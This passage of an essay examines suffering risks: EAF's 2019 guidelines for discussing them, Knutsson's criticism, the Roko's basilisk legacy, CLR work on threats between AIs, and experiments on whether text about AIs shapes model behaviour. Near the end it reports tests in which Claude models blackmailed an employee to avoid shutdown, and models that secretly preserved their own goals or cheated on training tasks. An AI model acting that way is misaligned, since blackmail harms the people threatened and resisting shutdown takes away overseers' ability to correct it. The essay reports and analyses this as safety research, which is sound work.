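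DiGiovanni was more cautious, writing that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction. The guide gives two reasons to expect s-risks to be very improbable: there is no direct evidence that they will happen, and most intelligent agents would have goals other than increasing suffering. DiGiovanni still thinks they may be likely enough to matter, because new technology could let powerful agents cause enormous suffering while pursuing those goals.

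The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano once guessed that s-risks were about 100 times less likely than other existential risks, and that the available ways to reduce them were perhaps ten times less effective. If he was right, an s-risk would have to be about 1,000 times as bad as extinction to deserve the same effort. People with different values will disagree about whether it would be that bad.

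Liu and Writer compare precautions against s-risks to seat belts. The chance of dying in a car accident in the next year is about 1 in 10,000, but people wear seat belts because they are easy to use and work. The analogy supports paying attention to small risks, but researchers can measure both the danger of driving and the benefit of seat belts from accident records, and nobody has such records for s-risks.

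The Center for Reducing Suffering addresses the comparison with Pascal most directly. Its essay describes a version of Pascal's mugging in which a stranger asks for $100 and promises to return an infinite amount of money tomorrow. One response is to ignore extremely small probabilities, but it is hard to say whether the limit should be one in a million, a billion or a trillion. The Center argues that s-risks are probably above any sensible limit.

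There are many separate routes to astronomical suffering. If there were ten independent routes, each with a 1% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 9.6%. Roko's argument, by contrast, needs all of its premises to be true, so each added premise can only make it less likely.

The figure of 9.6% depends on the routes being independent, and they may not be. If every route requires civilisation to spread through space, and that has a 5% chance of happening, the total risk cannot exceed 5%, however many routes there are. The Center for Reducing Suffering partly answers this by pointing out that if digital minds were impossible, people could still expand animal farming or create oppressive regimes. But those disasters would also need a vast population to reach a cosmic scale. The essay gives good reasons not to treat the probability as zero, and concedes that nobody can calculate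 it precisely.

The "many gods" objection to Pascal's wager has a counterpart in s-risk work, because an action meant to reduce s-risks may increase them. DiGiovanni discusses several examples. Persuading people to care about more kinds of minds could prevent cruelty, but it might also encourage future civilisations to create more of those minds, some of them miserable. Making AI follow human intentions could prevent accidents, but it could also help a cruel ruler. Researchers can investigate these effects, but uncertainty about what helps is still a bigger problem for s-risk work than the low probabilities are.

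### The three beliefs that worried EAF

In *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes*, Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019) gave advice on how to write about such futures without encouraging violence. They wrote the first version that March and updated it in September. They hoped people would follow it in everything from scholarly papers to personal blogs. They were most concerned about people who hold three beliefs at once.

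1. The future will probably contain more bad than good.
2. A person should always do whatever they calculate will have the best results, even if it breaks common-sense rules and nearly everyone else objects.
3. A person should take their own beliefs and goals literally and look for unconventional ways to act on them.

Someone who holds only the first belief may be gloomy and do nothing about it, but someone who holds all three could decide that ending humanity would prevent more harm than it caused, and that other people's objections are no reason to stop. Vollmer and colleagues thought the combination greatly increased the risk of harm without making it certain.

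The first belief depends on values as well as predictions. David Althaus, who helped write the guidelines, has suggested separating the two by expressing each as a ratio. The first ratio is how heavily a person weighs suffering against happiness, and the second is how much suffering they expect for each unit of happiness. If the product is greater than 1, that person should consider the future bad overall.

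Suppose two people both expect one unit of suffering for every ten units of happiness. If one counts suffering as twice as important as happiness, the suffering weighs only 0.2 times as much as the happiness, and the future looks good. If the other counts it as 20 times as important, the suffering weighs twice as much as the happiness, and the future looks bad. According to Vollmer and colleagues, most researchers who focus on reducing suffering expect the future to be very positive on empirical grounds. The best case for their work therefore depends on fairly strong moral assumptions or on how few other people are doing it.

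EAF was already discouraging the second belief, and its staff did not want to discourage the third in general because they considered it a core idea of effective altruism. So they asked people to promote the first belief less. This was a reasonable way to reduce the risk, but it meant discouraging people from promoting a philosophical view that someone can hold without any inclination to violence.

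### The four recommendations

Vollmer and colleagues first recommended that writers ask whether a reader might come away thinking that human extinction was a good idea. They preferred articles that discussed practical ways to reduce s-risks without mentioning how the future could be bad overall. If a text's central idea was dangerous, they wanted its author to reconsider publishing it. Authors could also circulate such texts among researchers as Google documents or PDF files without putting them on the public internet. EAF had already raised awareness of s-risks this way.

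They also asked writers who discussed the more fundamental questions to include some of the best arguments against pessimistic views. They wanted this to go "beyond academic norms", and suggested mentioning how widely effective altruists accept those arguments. If a writer could not resolve a conflict between cooperation and honesty, they wanted the writer to "side with honesty".

Their third recommendation was to promote cooperation and compromise among people with different values. The suggested reading included work by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on the "unilateralist's curse", which affects groups whose members can each act alone. If ten people each have a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that a disastrous act would be good, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of them will. People who wait for others to agree are less likely to do something terrible by mistake.

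The last recommendation was about vivid descriptions of suffering and of dystopian futures. Vollmer and colleagues thought these could lead people to make rash emotional decisions and misjudge how likely particular disasters were. They advised writers to use them only when they were essential to the point, and to add context and caveats. Daniel had done much of this two years earlier, when he told his audience straight away that Greta's story would not come true.

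The guidelines completely rejected violence in the name of reducing suffering, though Vollmer and colleagues knew of no specific cases. They argued that violence would harm people and violate their values, and that an attempt to cause extinction would probably fail and might increase suffering. It would also ruin the reputation of people who work on s-risks and shut them out of AI safety research. Vollmer and colleagues thought careful communication could help these people recruit talent and attract large donors.

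### Beckstead's companion guidelines

EAF had worked out a pair of guidelines with Nick Beckstead, who was then at the Open Philanthropy Project, a large grantmaker. In *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks*, Beckstead (2019) asked people who mainly wanted to prevent human extinction to acknowledge that humanity might survive and still have a future that contained a great deal of suffering. He also asked them to state assumptions that suffering-focused readers might reject, such as that future lives will be good on average.

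Beckstead recommended that writers also mention ways to prevent astronomical suffering, but only if they felt comfortable doing so and thought it might help, the audience was likely to be receptive, and they followed EAF's guidelines. He put the recommendation in bold because it was especially important to EAF. Like EAF, he told people to put truth before cooperation when the two conflicted, and specifically not to exaggerate an idea's plausibility or cite work that did not deserve it.

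Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, endorsed Beckstead's guidelines, as did the Center for Applied Rationality, the Open Philanthropy Project, Bostrom and several other people and organisations in effective altruism. Neither document was originally meant for the general public. Vollmer and colleagues asked readers to check with Stefan Torges, one of EAF's directors, before sharing theirs, and Beckstead wrote that his was not intended for publication.

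### Knutsson's criticism and EAF's reply

Simon Knutsson, a philosophy PhD student at Stockholm University who had worked for the Foundational Research Institute, received both guidelines from Torges in July 2019. He objected to them and asked the institute to remove him from its website. In October, he published a long criticism, *Problems in effective altruism and existential risk and what to do about them* (Knutsson, 2019). Copies of both guidelines are now on his website.

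Knutsson had a personal stake in the matter. Critics of negative utilitarianism, the view that people should only minimise suffering, say it would favour destroying the world. In *The World Destruction Argument*, Knutsson replied that traditional utilitarianism has a similar problem, because it would favour killing everyone and replacing them with happier beings if that maximised well-being. Vollmer and colleagues link to his paper near their warning about risky content. After a journal accepted the paper, Torges asked whether he had considered changing the title or abstract. Knutsson refused, and Torges did not press him.

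Knutsson gave other examples of what he considered pressure on debate. Vollmer told him he might have discouraged someone from publishing a forum post if it had used a "world destruction" framing. Torges contacted a professor who had given a seminar on pessimism about the future, though Knutsson did not know what Torges said. Knutsson also wrote that he was told, in essence, that he could probably get funding if he followed the guidelines.

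The Open Philanthropy Project awarded EAF $1 million in July 2019, and Beckstead was one of the two people who investigated the grant. EAF's guidelines suggested that writers cite Beckstead's dissertation and work by several of his colleagues. Knutsson asked whether the grant had depended on the guidelines. Knutsson (2019) reports being told by Torges first that he could not share more information, and later that EAF was not interested in discussing the issue with Knutsson. The Open Philanthropy Project replied that it had nothing to add to its public page about the grant.

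In its review of 2019, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) explained the guidelines as a way to bring people who worked on s-risks closer to people who worked on extinction, because the two groups had collaborated little. It also expected the guidelines to increase "interest in s-risks by major funders", and mentioned the Open Philanthropy grant as an example. This connects the guidelines with funding but does not show that the grantmaker required them, and Knutsson acknowledged that he did not have conclusive evidence for everything he criticised.

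EAF conceded that it should have sought feedback more systematically and published the full guidelines sooner. It made them public in December 2019, after some people in its community had asked for more openness. A reader who commented on the review still thought the exchange was lopsided, because suffering-focused writers had to present arguments against their own moral views, while people who mainly want to prevent extinction only had to mention astronomical suffering, which they already have reasons to oppose.

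Vollmer replied that both sides were supposed to mention moral uncertainty and each other's concerns. He thought balanced arguments would persuade a larger number of effective altruists, and that most feedback on the guidelines had been positive. The reader still saw a difference between the two sides but accepted that the arrangement might be fair. Vollmer also said the guidelines left people free to argue against working on extinction risks. He was more worried about arguments for voluntary human extinction, which he thought might inspire riskier writing.

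Knutsson doubted that fear of violence was the whole explanation. He pointed out that Beckstead and several people who had endorsed his guidelines promoted moral theories that can also justify killing, and he found it hard to believe that they were so worried about dangerous ideas. Both sets of guidelines partly answer this by warning against naive consequentialism and recommending an essay by Yudkowsky on why the ends do not justify the means among humans. But Knutsson was right that EAF singled out only one possible motive for violence, since someone determined to create a vast and happy future could also decide that a few murders were worthwhile.

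He also had a good case against the secrecy. Under EAF's honesty rule, writers may not say anything false, but they may leave out pessimistic views they hold. Readers who know about the guidelines can allow for this. In the summer of 2019 most readers didn't know about them, so they couldn't tell whether an author had no pessimistic views or had chosen to leave them out.

### Whether the basilisk influenced this advice

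Several of these practices look like lessons from the basilisk affair, and the table lists the closest parallels. But none of the writers who recommended the practices cited the basilisk as a reason for them.

| Practice | Reason given | Parallel in the basilisk affair |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing some texts only among researchers | To keep people from contemplating causing extinction | Yudkowsky's removal of Roko's post |
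| Adding context to vivid descriptions of suffering | To prevent rash decisions and mistaken ideas about likelihood | The distress of some of Roko's readers |
| Explaining why s-risks differ from Pascal's wager | To show that the risk is not negligible | The comparison of Roko's argument with the wager |
| Looking for AI designs that make threats less harmful | To prevent destructive conflicts between AIs | Roko's request for an AI that could not threaten its supporters |

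Vollmer and colleagues could have mentioned the basilisk when they warned about damage to their reputation, but they wrote only about the damage that violence or support for extinction would do. Daniel could also have mentioned it in 2017, when he discussed the worry that s-risks might seem too weird to attract support. He said that ten years earlier almost everyone had ridiculed fears about superintelligent AI or confused them with *The Terminator*. By 2017, Bill Gates had endorsed Bostrom's book on the subject. Daniel took this as evidence that a strange cause can win support if its arguments are good.

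These writers may have had the basilisk in mind and kept quiet to avoid giving it more attention, but their silence would look the same if they had never thought about it. MIRI's endorsement does not settle the question either, since Beckstead gives other reasons for his advice in his guidelines. EAF's guidelines also link to Bostrom's paper on information hazards, a topic that LessWrong users had discussed in connection with the ban. But the paper covers many kinds of dangerous information, so EAF may have cited it for reasons other than the basilisk.

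At least one s-risk author, Kaj Sotala, has referred to the affair. Sotala, who wrote a paper on s-risks with Lukas Gloor in 2017, shared an introduction to the subject on LessWrong. In the discussion, one user said s-risks had always been part of the site's conventional wisdom and mentioned an "infamous scandal" about one class of them. Neither the user nor Sotala named the scandal, but it was almost certainly the basilisk.

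Sotala disagreed that s-risks had been conventional wisdom. He recalled that people had reacted to the scandal either with "Let's Never Talk About This Again" or by constantly complaining about how the site had handled it. He had never seen anyone conclude that the scandal pointed to an important group of risks that deserved separate work. Another user replied that LessWrong had discussed such risks in 2012 and occasionally since. Sotala was giving his impression of what people on LessWrong had failed to learn, and he did not say that the scandal had changed how he wrote about s-risks.

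The user cousin_it, who apparently gave Roko's basilisk its full name, also joined that discussion and said the introduction was clearly the most important thing he had read on LessWrong in a long time. He had known that s-risks were much less likely than extinction, so he had wrongly assumed that he did not need to worry about them.

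## The dispute over discussing AI threats openly

Some people who work on s-risks think carefully about AIs that make threats, which Yudkowsky tried to stop LessWrong's readers from doing. Their main reason is that a threat gives an AI a motive to cause suffering. An AI that is indifferent to people might kill them all but would gain nothing by hurting them first, while an AI that wants a concession from someone who cares about suffering could gain a lot by threatening to cause it. If the other side refuses and the AI carries out the threat, it could cause suffering on an enormous scale.

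A threat to torture people works only on a target that cares about their suffering. It might sway an AI that shares human values, or the humans in charge of one, but it would not sway an AI that wants only paperclips. Teaching AIs to care about suffering is therefore only a partial answer, because it also makes them vulnerable to such threats from other AIs.

### Threats between AIs

Much of this research comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) treats extortion as one of several ways powerful AIs might fail to cooperate. Carrying out a threat is usually bad for both sides, since the victim suffers and the threatener uses up resources and risks retaliation. Both would do better with a deal, so Clifton asks why capable agents might fail to reach one, and borrows answers from research on why countries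 go to war.

In one of Clifton's examples, two countries want the same territory and cannot divide it. Suppose the territory is worth 100 to each, the first country would win a war 60% of the time, and each side would lose 20 by fighting. War is worth 40 on average to the first country (60 − 20) and 20 to the second (40 − 20). If both trusted the same war simulator, they could run it once and give the territory to the simulated winner. That would be worth 60 and 40 on average, which is 20 more for each side than war. But the plan may fail if the countries hide their true strength and cannot agree on the odds, or if the loser can ignore the result and fight anyway.

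AIs might be better than countries at keeping such promises, because they could inspect each other's code or build successors that cannot back down. The same abilities would make their threats more believable. Clifton compares the danger to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, but if both do it at once, they crash.

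DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, gives an example of such a crash. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a disputed resource, but each needs time to check what the other has done. Both may lock in the demand before they find out, and the two demands then add up to 120% of the resource.

*CLR's work on multi-agent systems* disputes that superintelligent AIs will be clever enough to avoid such disasters, though it acknowledges that some very smart people disagree. In DiGiovanni's example, intelligence may not be enough because a cautious AI that foresees the danger and waits lets the other AI commit first.

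CLR's researchers have also worked on surrogate goals, which are meant to make threats less harmful. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob can instruct the AI agent that makes his decisions, in advance, to treat Alice burning $100 as just as bad as her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. She is as likely as before to get her way, but if the agent refuses and she follows through, Bob loses nothing. The surrogate goal works only if Alice believes the agent has it.

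Oesterheld and colleagues tested this on language models, using 101 scenarios that each paired an ordinary threat with an equally costly harmless one. They wanted a model to respond to both in the same way. Instructing the model to do so worked much less well than training it further on suitable examples or splitting the task into three steps. In the three-step method, a model identifies the harmless threat, translates it into the ordinary one, and then answers the translation in a fresh conversation. Nothing in that conversation indicates that the real threat is harmless, so the model has no reason to treat it more lightly. The three-step method had the fewest side effects on the model's other behaviour.

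Surrogate goals are a type of safe Pareto improvement, which is a change to bargaining strategies that leaves everyone better off whatever strategies they started with. DiGiovanni warns that AIs, or the people overseeing them, may not adopt these improvements and may make early commitments that rule them out.

Alice and Bob exist at the same time, unlike Roko's AI and the donors it punishes, so she can tell him what she wants while he can still do it. Clifton's agenda includes some questions close to timeless decision theory, but an AI can make an ordinary threat without that theory.

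The best objections to the basilisk are also weaker against threats between AIs. Nobody in 2010 could read a future AI's code to find out whether it was bluffing, but two AIs might be able to read each other's. An AI might also precommit to carrying out its threat.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) also studies traits that could make an AI dangerous in a conflict. In *Measurement Research Agenda*, Taylor lists a tendency to make large threats, a tendency to punish wrongdoers too harshly, and spite, or wanting to frustrate what others want. Of these traits, Roko's AI needed only a willingness to make threats, because it punished people out of calculation. According to CLR's *Model Persona Research Agenda*, its researchers have since moved from measuring such traits to studying how they arise and how to steer them. They now also consider AIs that might want to cause suffering outside any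 conflict.

### The case for caution and the case for openness

Some people would rather discuss these threats less, or only in private. They worry that text about AI threats might give a future AI the idea of making such threats, and that someone might repair a failed argument like Roko's, which was Yudkowsky's main fear. The subject also frightens some readers, and its resemblance to the basilisk invites ridicule.

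The worry about repairs applies mostly to acausal blackmail, since ordinary threats already work. Research on ordinary threats has a different drawback, because it can help both sides. Someone who learns how an AI could make a believable promise also learns something about how it could make a believable threat. This is a reason to be careful about publishing particular results, but not to avoid the whole subject. LessWrong's ban probably made both the fear and the ridicule worse.

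*ASI Already Knows About Torture*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for discussing AI threats openly. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.) It responds mainly to the worry that such discussion could give an AI ideas, arguing that this risk is small and that the benefits far outweigh it.

The author first argues that strange threats wouldn't work well on most people. If someone threatened to make 10⁵⁰ simulated beings suffer for a billion subjective years unless the president of the United States obeyed, the president would think the person was crazy and ignore the threat. Even a philosopher who cared about simulated beings would be easier to frighten with harm to their family, career or reputation. Anyone willing to torture simulations would presumably be willing to make those threats too.

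This argument is convincing about threats against today's politicians, but an AI that cared about all suffering might take a threat of mass suffering seriously, and it would have no family or career to threaten instead. The argument also weakens the author's call for more people to work on the problem. If such threats would rarely succeed, preventing them is less urgent, even though discussing them is safer.

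The second argument is that a superintelligence would not need human help to think of threats. The author compares the worry to a snail fearing that it might give humans the idea of slime. Such an AI will have read the whole internet. People have threatened each other with eternal torment for thousands of years, and drug cartels and authoritarian governments threaten people's families today. An AI far cleverer than any human seems unlikely to miss the idea just because a few researchers kept quiet.

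But an AI can know about threats without being inclined to make them, just as most adults know what blackmail is but few commit it. The more serious worry is that text about AIs making threats might teach an AI that AIs behave this way. That could also affect AIs much weaker than a superintelligence.

Finally, the author argues that a small closed group is unlikely to solve a complicated problem, and that humanity should not rely entirely on a few researchers' judgement. This is a good argument for involving more people, though a group can grow without publishing everything. The Center on Long-Term Risk already works partly in the open. It lists 140 research outputs since 2009, including papers, agendas and forum posts, and has offered potential collaborators access to a private code repository for its tests of how AIs bargain.

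The post drew little response beyond an exchange with one critic, who accepted that the arguments had merit but thought there were plausible replies, and recommended keeping roughly the current level of caution. The critic was more concerned about the decision to publish. Since publication can always wait but is hard to undo, the critic thought the author should first have discussed the argument privately with those who were most worried. Acting alone risked the unilateralist's curse that EAF had warned about in 2019. The critic also disliked the author's attention-grabbing presentation.

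The author replied that several private conversations had already taken place, that none had been persuasive, and asked for better counterarguments. The critic had already warned that people who think a subject is dangerous will avoid discussing its details in public, so public debate may lean towards openness even if the cautious side has better arguments. This is a fair warning, but anyone could also use it to protect a mistaken taboo, because outsiders cannot weigh arguments they haven't seen.

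### Does text about AIs change how AIs behave?

Researchers have begun to test whether language models learn how to behave from what people write about AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained several small models from scratch on text that differed only in its material about AIs. They then gave each model thousands of situations with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and must choose between following its developers' goals and secretly preserving its own.

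The table shows how often each model chose the bad action. For the last two models, the researchers added millions of AI-written documents, including news articles, research papers and science fiction, about situations like those in some of the questions. These documents made up about 1% of the training text.

| Training text | Bad choices on questions the documents matched | Bad choices on other questions |
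|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

These results lend some support to the worry about giving AIs ideas. Removing most discussion of AI improved the models' choices, so what people write does seem to affect them. But the filter flagged more than 9% of the training data, including general discussion of AI and stories about evil machines, so it is unclear how much of the improvement, if any, came from removing discussion of threats.

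The documents about badly behaved AIs are a closer test, and they did little harm. Tice and colleagues generated about 7.4 million of them, more than 50,000 for every research output on CLR's list. These documents raised the rate of bad choices by six percentage points on matching questions and had no effect on other questions. A few essays about threats would make up a far smaller share of any large model's training text. Journalists and screenwriters have also presumably written much more about AIs tormenting people than s-risk researchers have, so the researchers would change little by staying silent.

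Most models go through further training that teaches them to be helpful and safe. After that stage, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs made fewer bad choices than the one trained on ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. But they also found that harmful effects could last when they added the documents at other stages of training.

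The most useful finding for writers is that adding good examples helped much more than removing bad ones. In many of the helpful documents, an AI considers doing something harmful and decides against it. Mentioning a bad action is therefore not enough to make a text harmful, and an essay about how an AI could refuse to make threats might even help. But these were small models answering multiple-choice questions, so the results cannot show how a powerful AI would behave in a real conflict.

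In Anthropic's fictional tests, some Claude models made actual threats, blackmailing an employee to avoid a shutdown, for example by threatening to reveal an affair. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports blackmail rates of up to 96% for Claude Opus 4. In a longer technical account, *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude that safety training had not prepared the models for such situations, so they fell back on what they had learned about how AIs behave from earlier text, probably including science fiction. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

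Kutasov and colleagues then trained experimental models on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about AIs that behave well. This training cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. Teaching a model to give people thoughtful advice about their own ethical dilemmas reduced misbehaviour in the tests to about zero.

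This is good evidence that text about AIs can change whether a model makes threats. It is weaker evidence that discussing threats is harmful, because Kutasov and colleagues added good examples and did not measure the effect of removing discussion of threats. The blackmail also supports one argument for openness, since the models used an ordinary secret against an ordinary person and needed no theory about simulated minds to do so.

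Other experiments suggest that such effects can be shallow, and that changing what a model reads about AIs does not reliably change how it behaves. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on models that learn to cheat on their training tasks and then start to misbehave more widely. Documents that broke the link between cheating and bad character prevented the wider misbehaviour. But *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar experiment on a different model, in which about 56,000 documents presenting such cheating as compatible with good behaviour did not prevent the wider misbehaviour.

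The effect could also grow as AIs become more capable. *Alignment midtraining for animals* reports the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger's concern that the problem may become far worse once models start to think of themselves as superhuman AIs. Most writing about superhuman AIs is much darker than writing about helpful chatbots. Writing about s-risks adds to this darker material, which is a better reason for caution than the fear that a superintelligence would think of threats only if people wrote about them.

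None of these experiments tested writing about threats of mass suffering. Taylor has proposed a related study on whether descriptions of spiteful people in training data make models more spiteful. Researchers could test the worry directly by training otherwise identical models with and without essays about AI threats, then seeing which ones make threats when they bargain. Until someone does, the evidence favours openly discussing how to prevent such threats, while taking more care with vivid stories in which an AI makes them and wins.

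### Why few people discuss s-risks

The basilisk's reputation might be part of why s-risks get so little attention, but there are simpler explanations. In a short LessWrong thread, the user Ratios asked why people on the site barely discussed s-risks, and suggested that they might think s-risks too improbable, be scared to discuss them, or want to avoid writing text that could bring them about.

One person answered that the main reason was improbability, since an AI that used people's atoms for something else would be unlikely to keep suffering beings around. This is a sensible reason to think extinction is more likely than endless suffering. But it does not cover threats, because an AI that wants to pressure someone has a reason to keep its victims alive.

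Other replies pointed out that people weigh suffering very differently, and that many care more about creating good experiences than about preventing bad ones. People also disagree about what counts as an s-risk and whether s-risks are more than a tiny part of existential risk. Someone who gives s-risks less weight could support AI safety work in general and see no need for a separate field.

People interested in s-risks have given other reasons why few people work on them. The subject is depressing, and some people wrongly assume that only those who care about nothing but suffering would work on it. Much of the writing is abstract and hard for beginners to follow. There are also few jobs, so someone who accepts every argument for the work may still have no way to do it. The Center on Long-Term Risk, one of the main organisations in the field, said it was hoping to raise just $400,000 to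 complete its 2026 budget.

Nobody in the LessWrong thread mentioned the basilisk. That is weak evidence against stigma, since the thread had only a few comments and people who find a subject frightening or embarrassing are unlikely to discuss it. But ridicule alone cannot explain the neglect of extreme suffering, because the idea that AI might cause extinction overcame similar ridicule and attracted far more researchers and money. Different values and the low perceived probability of extreme suffering can explain that gap without the basilisk, since someone who thinks extinction is much more likely has a reason to work on it first.
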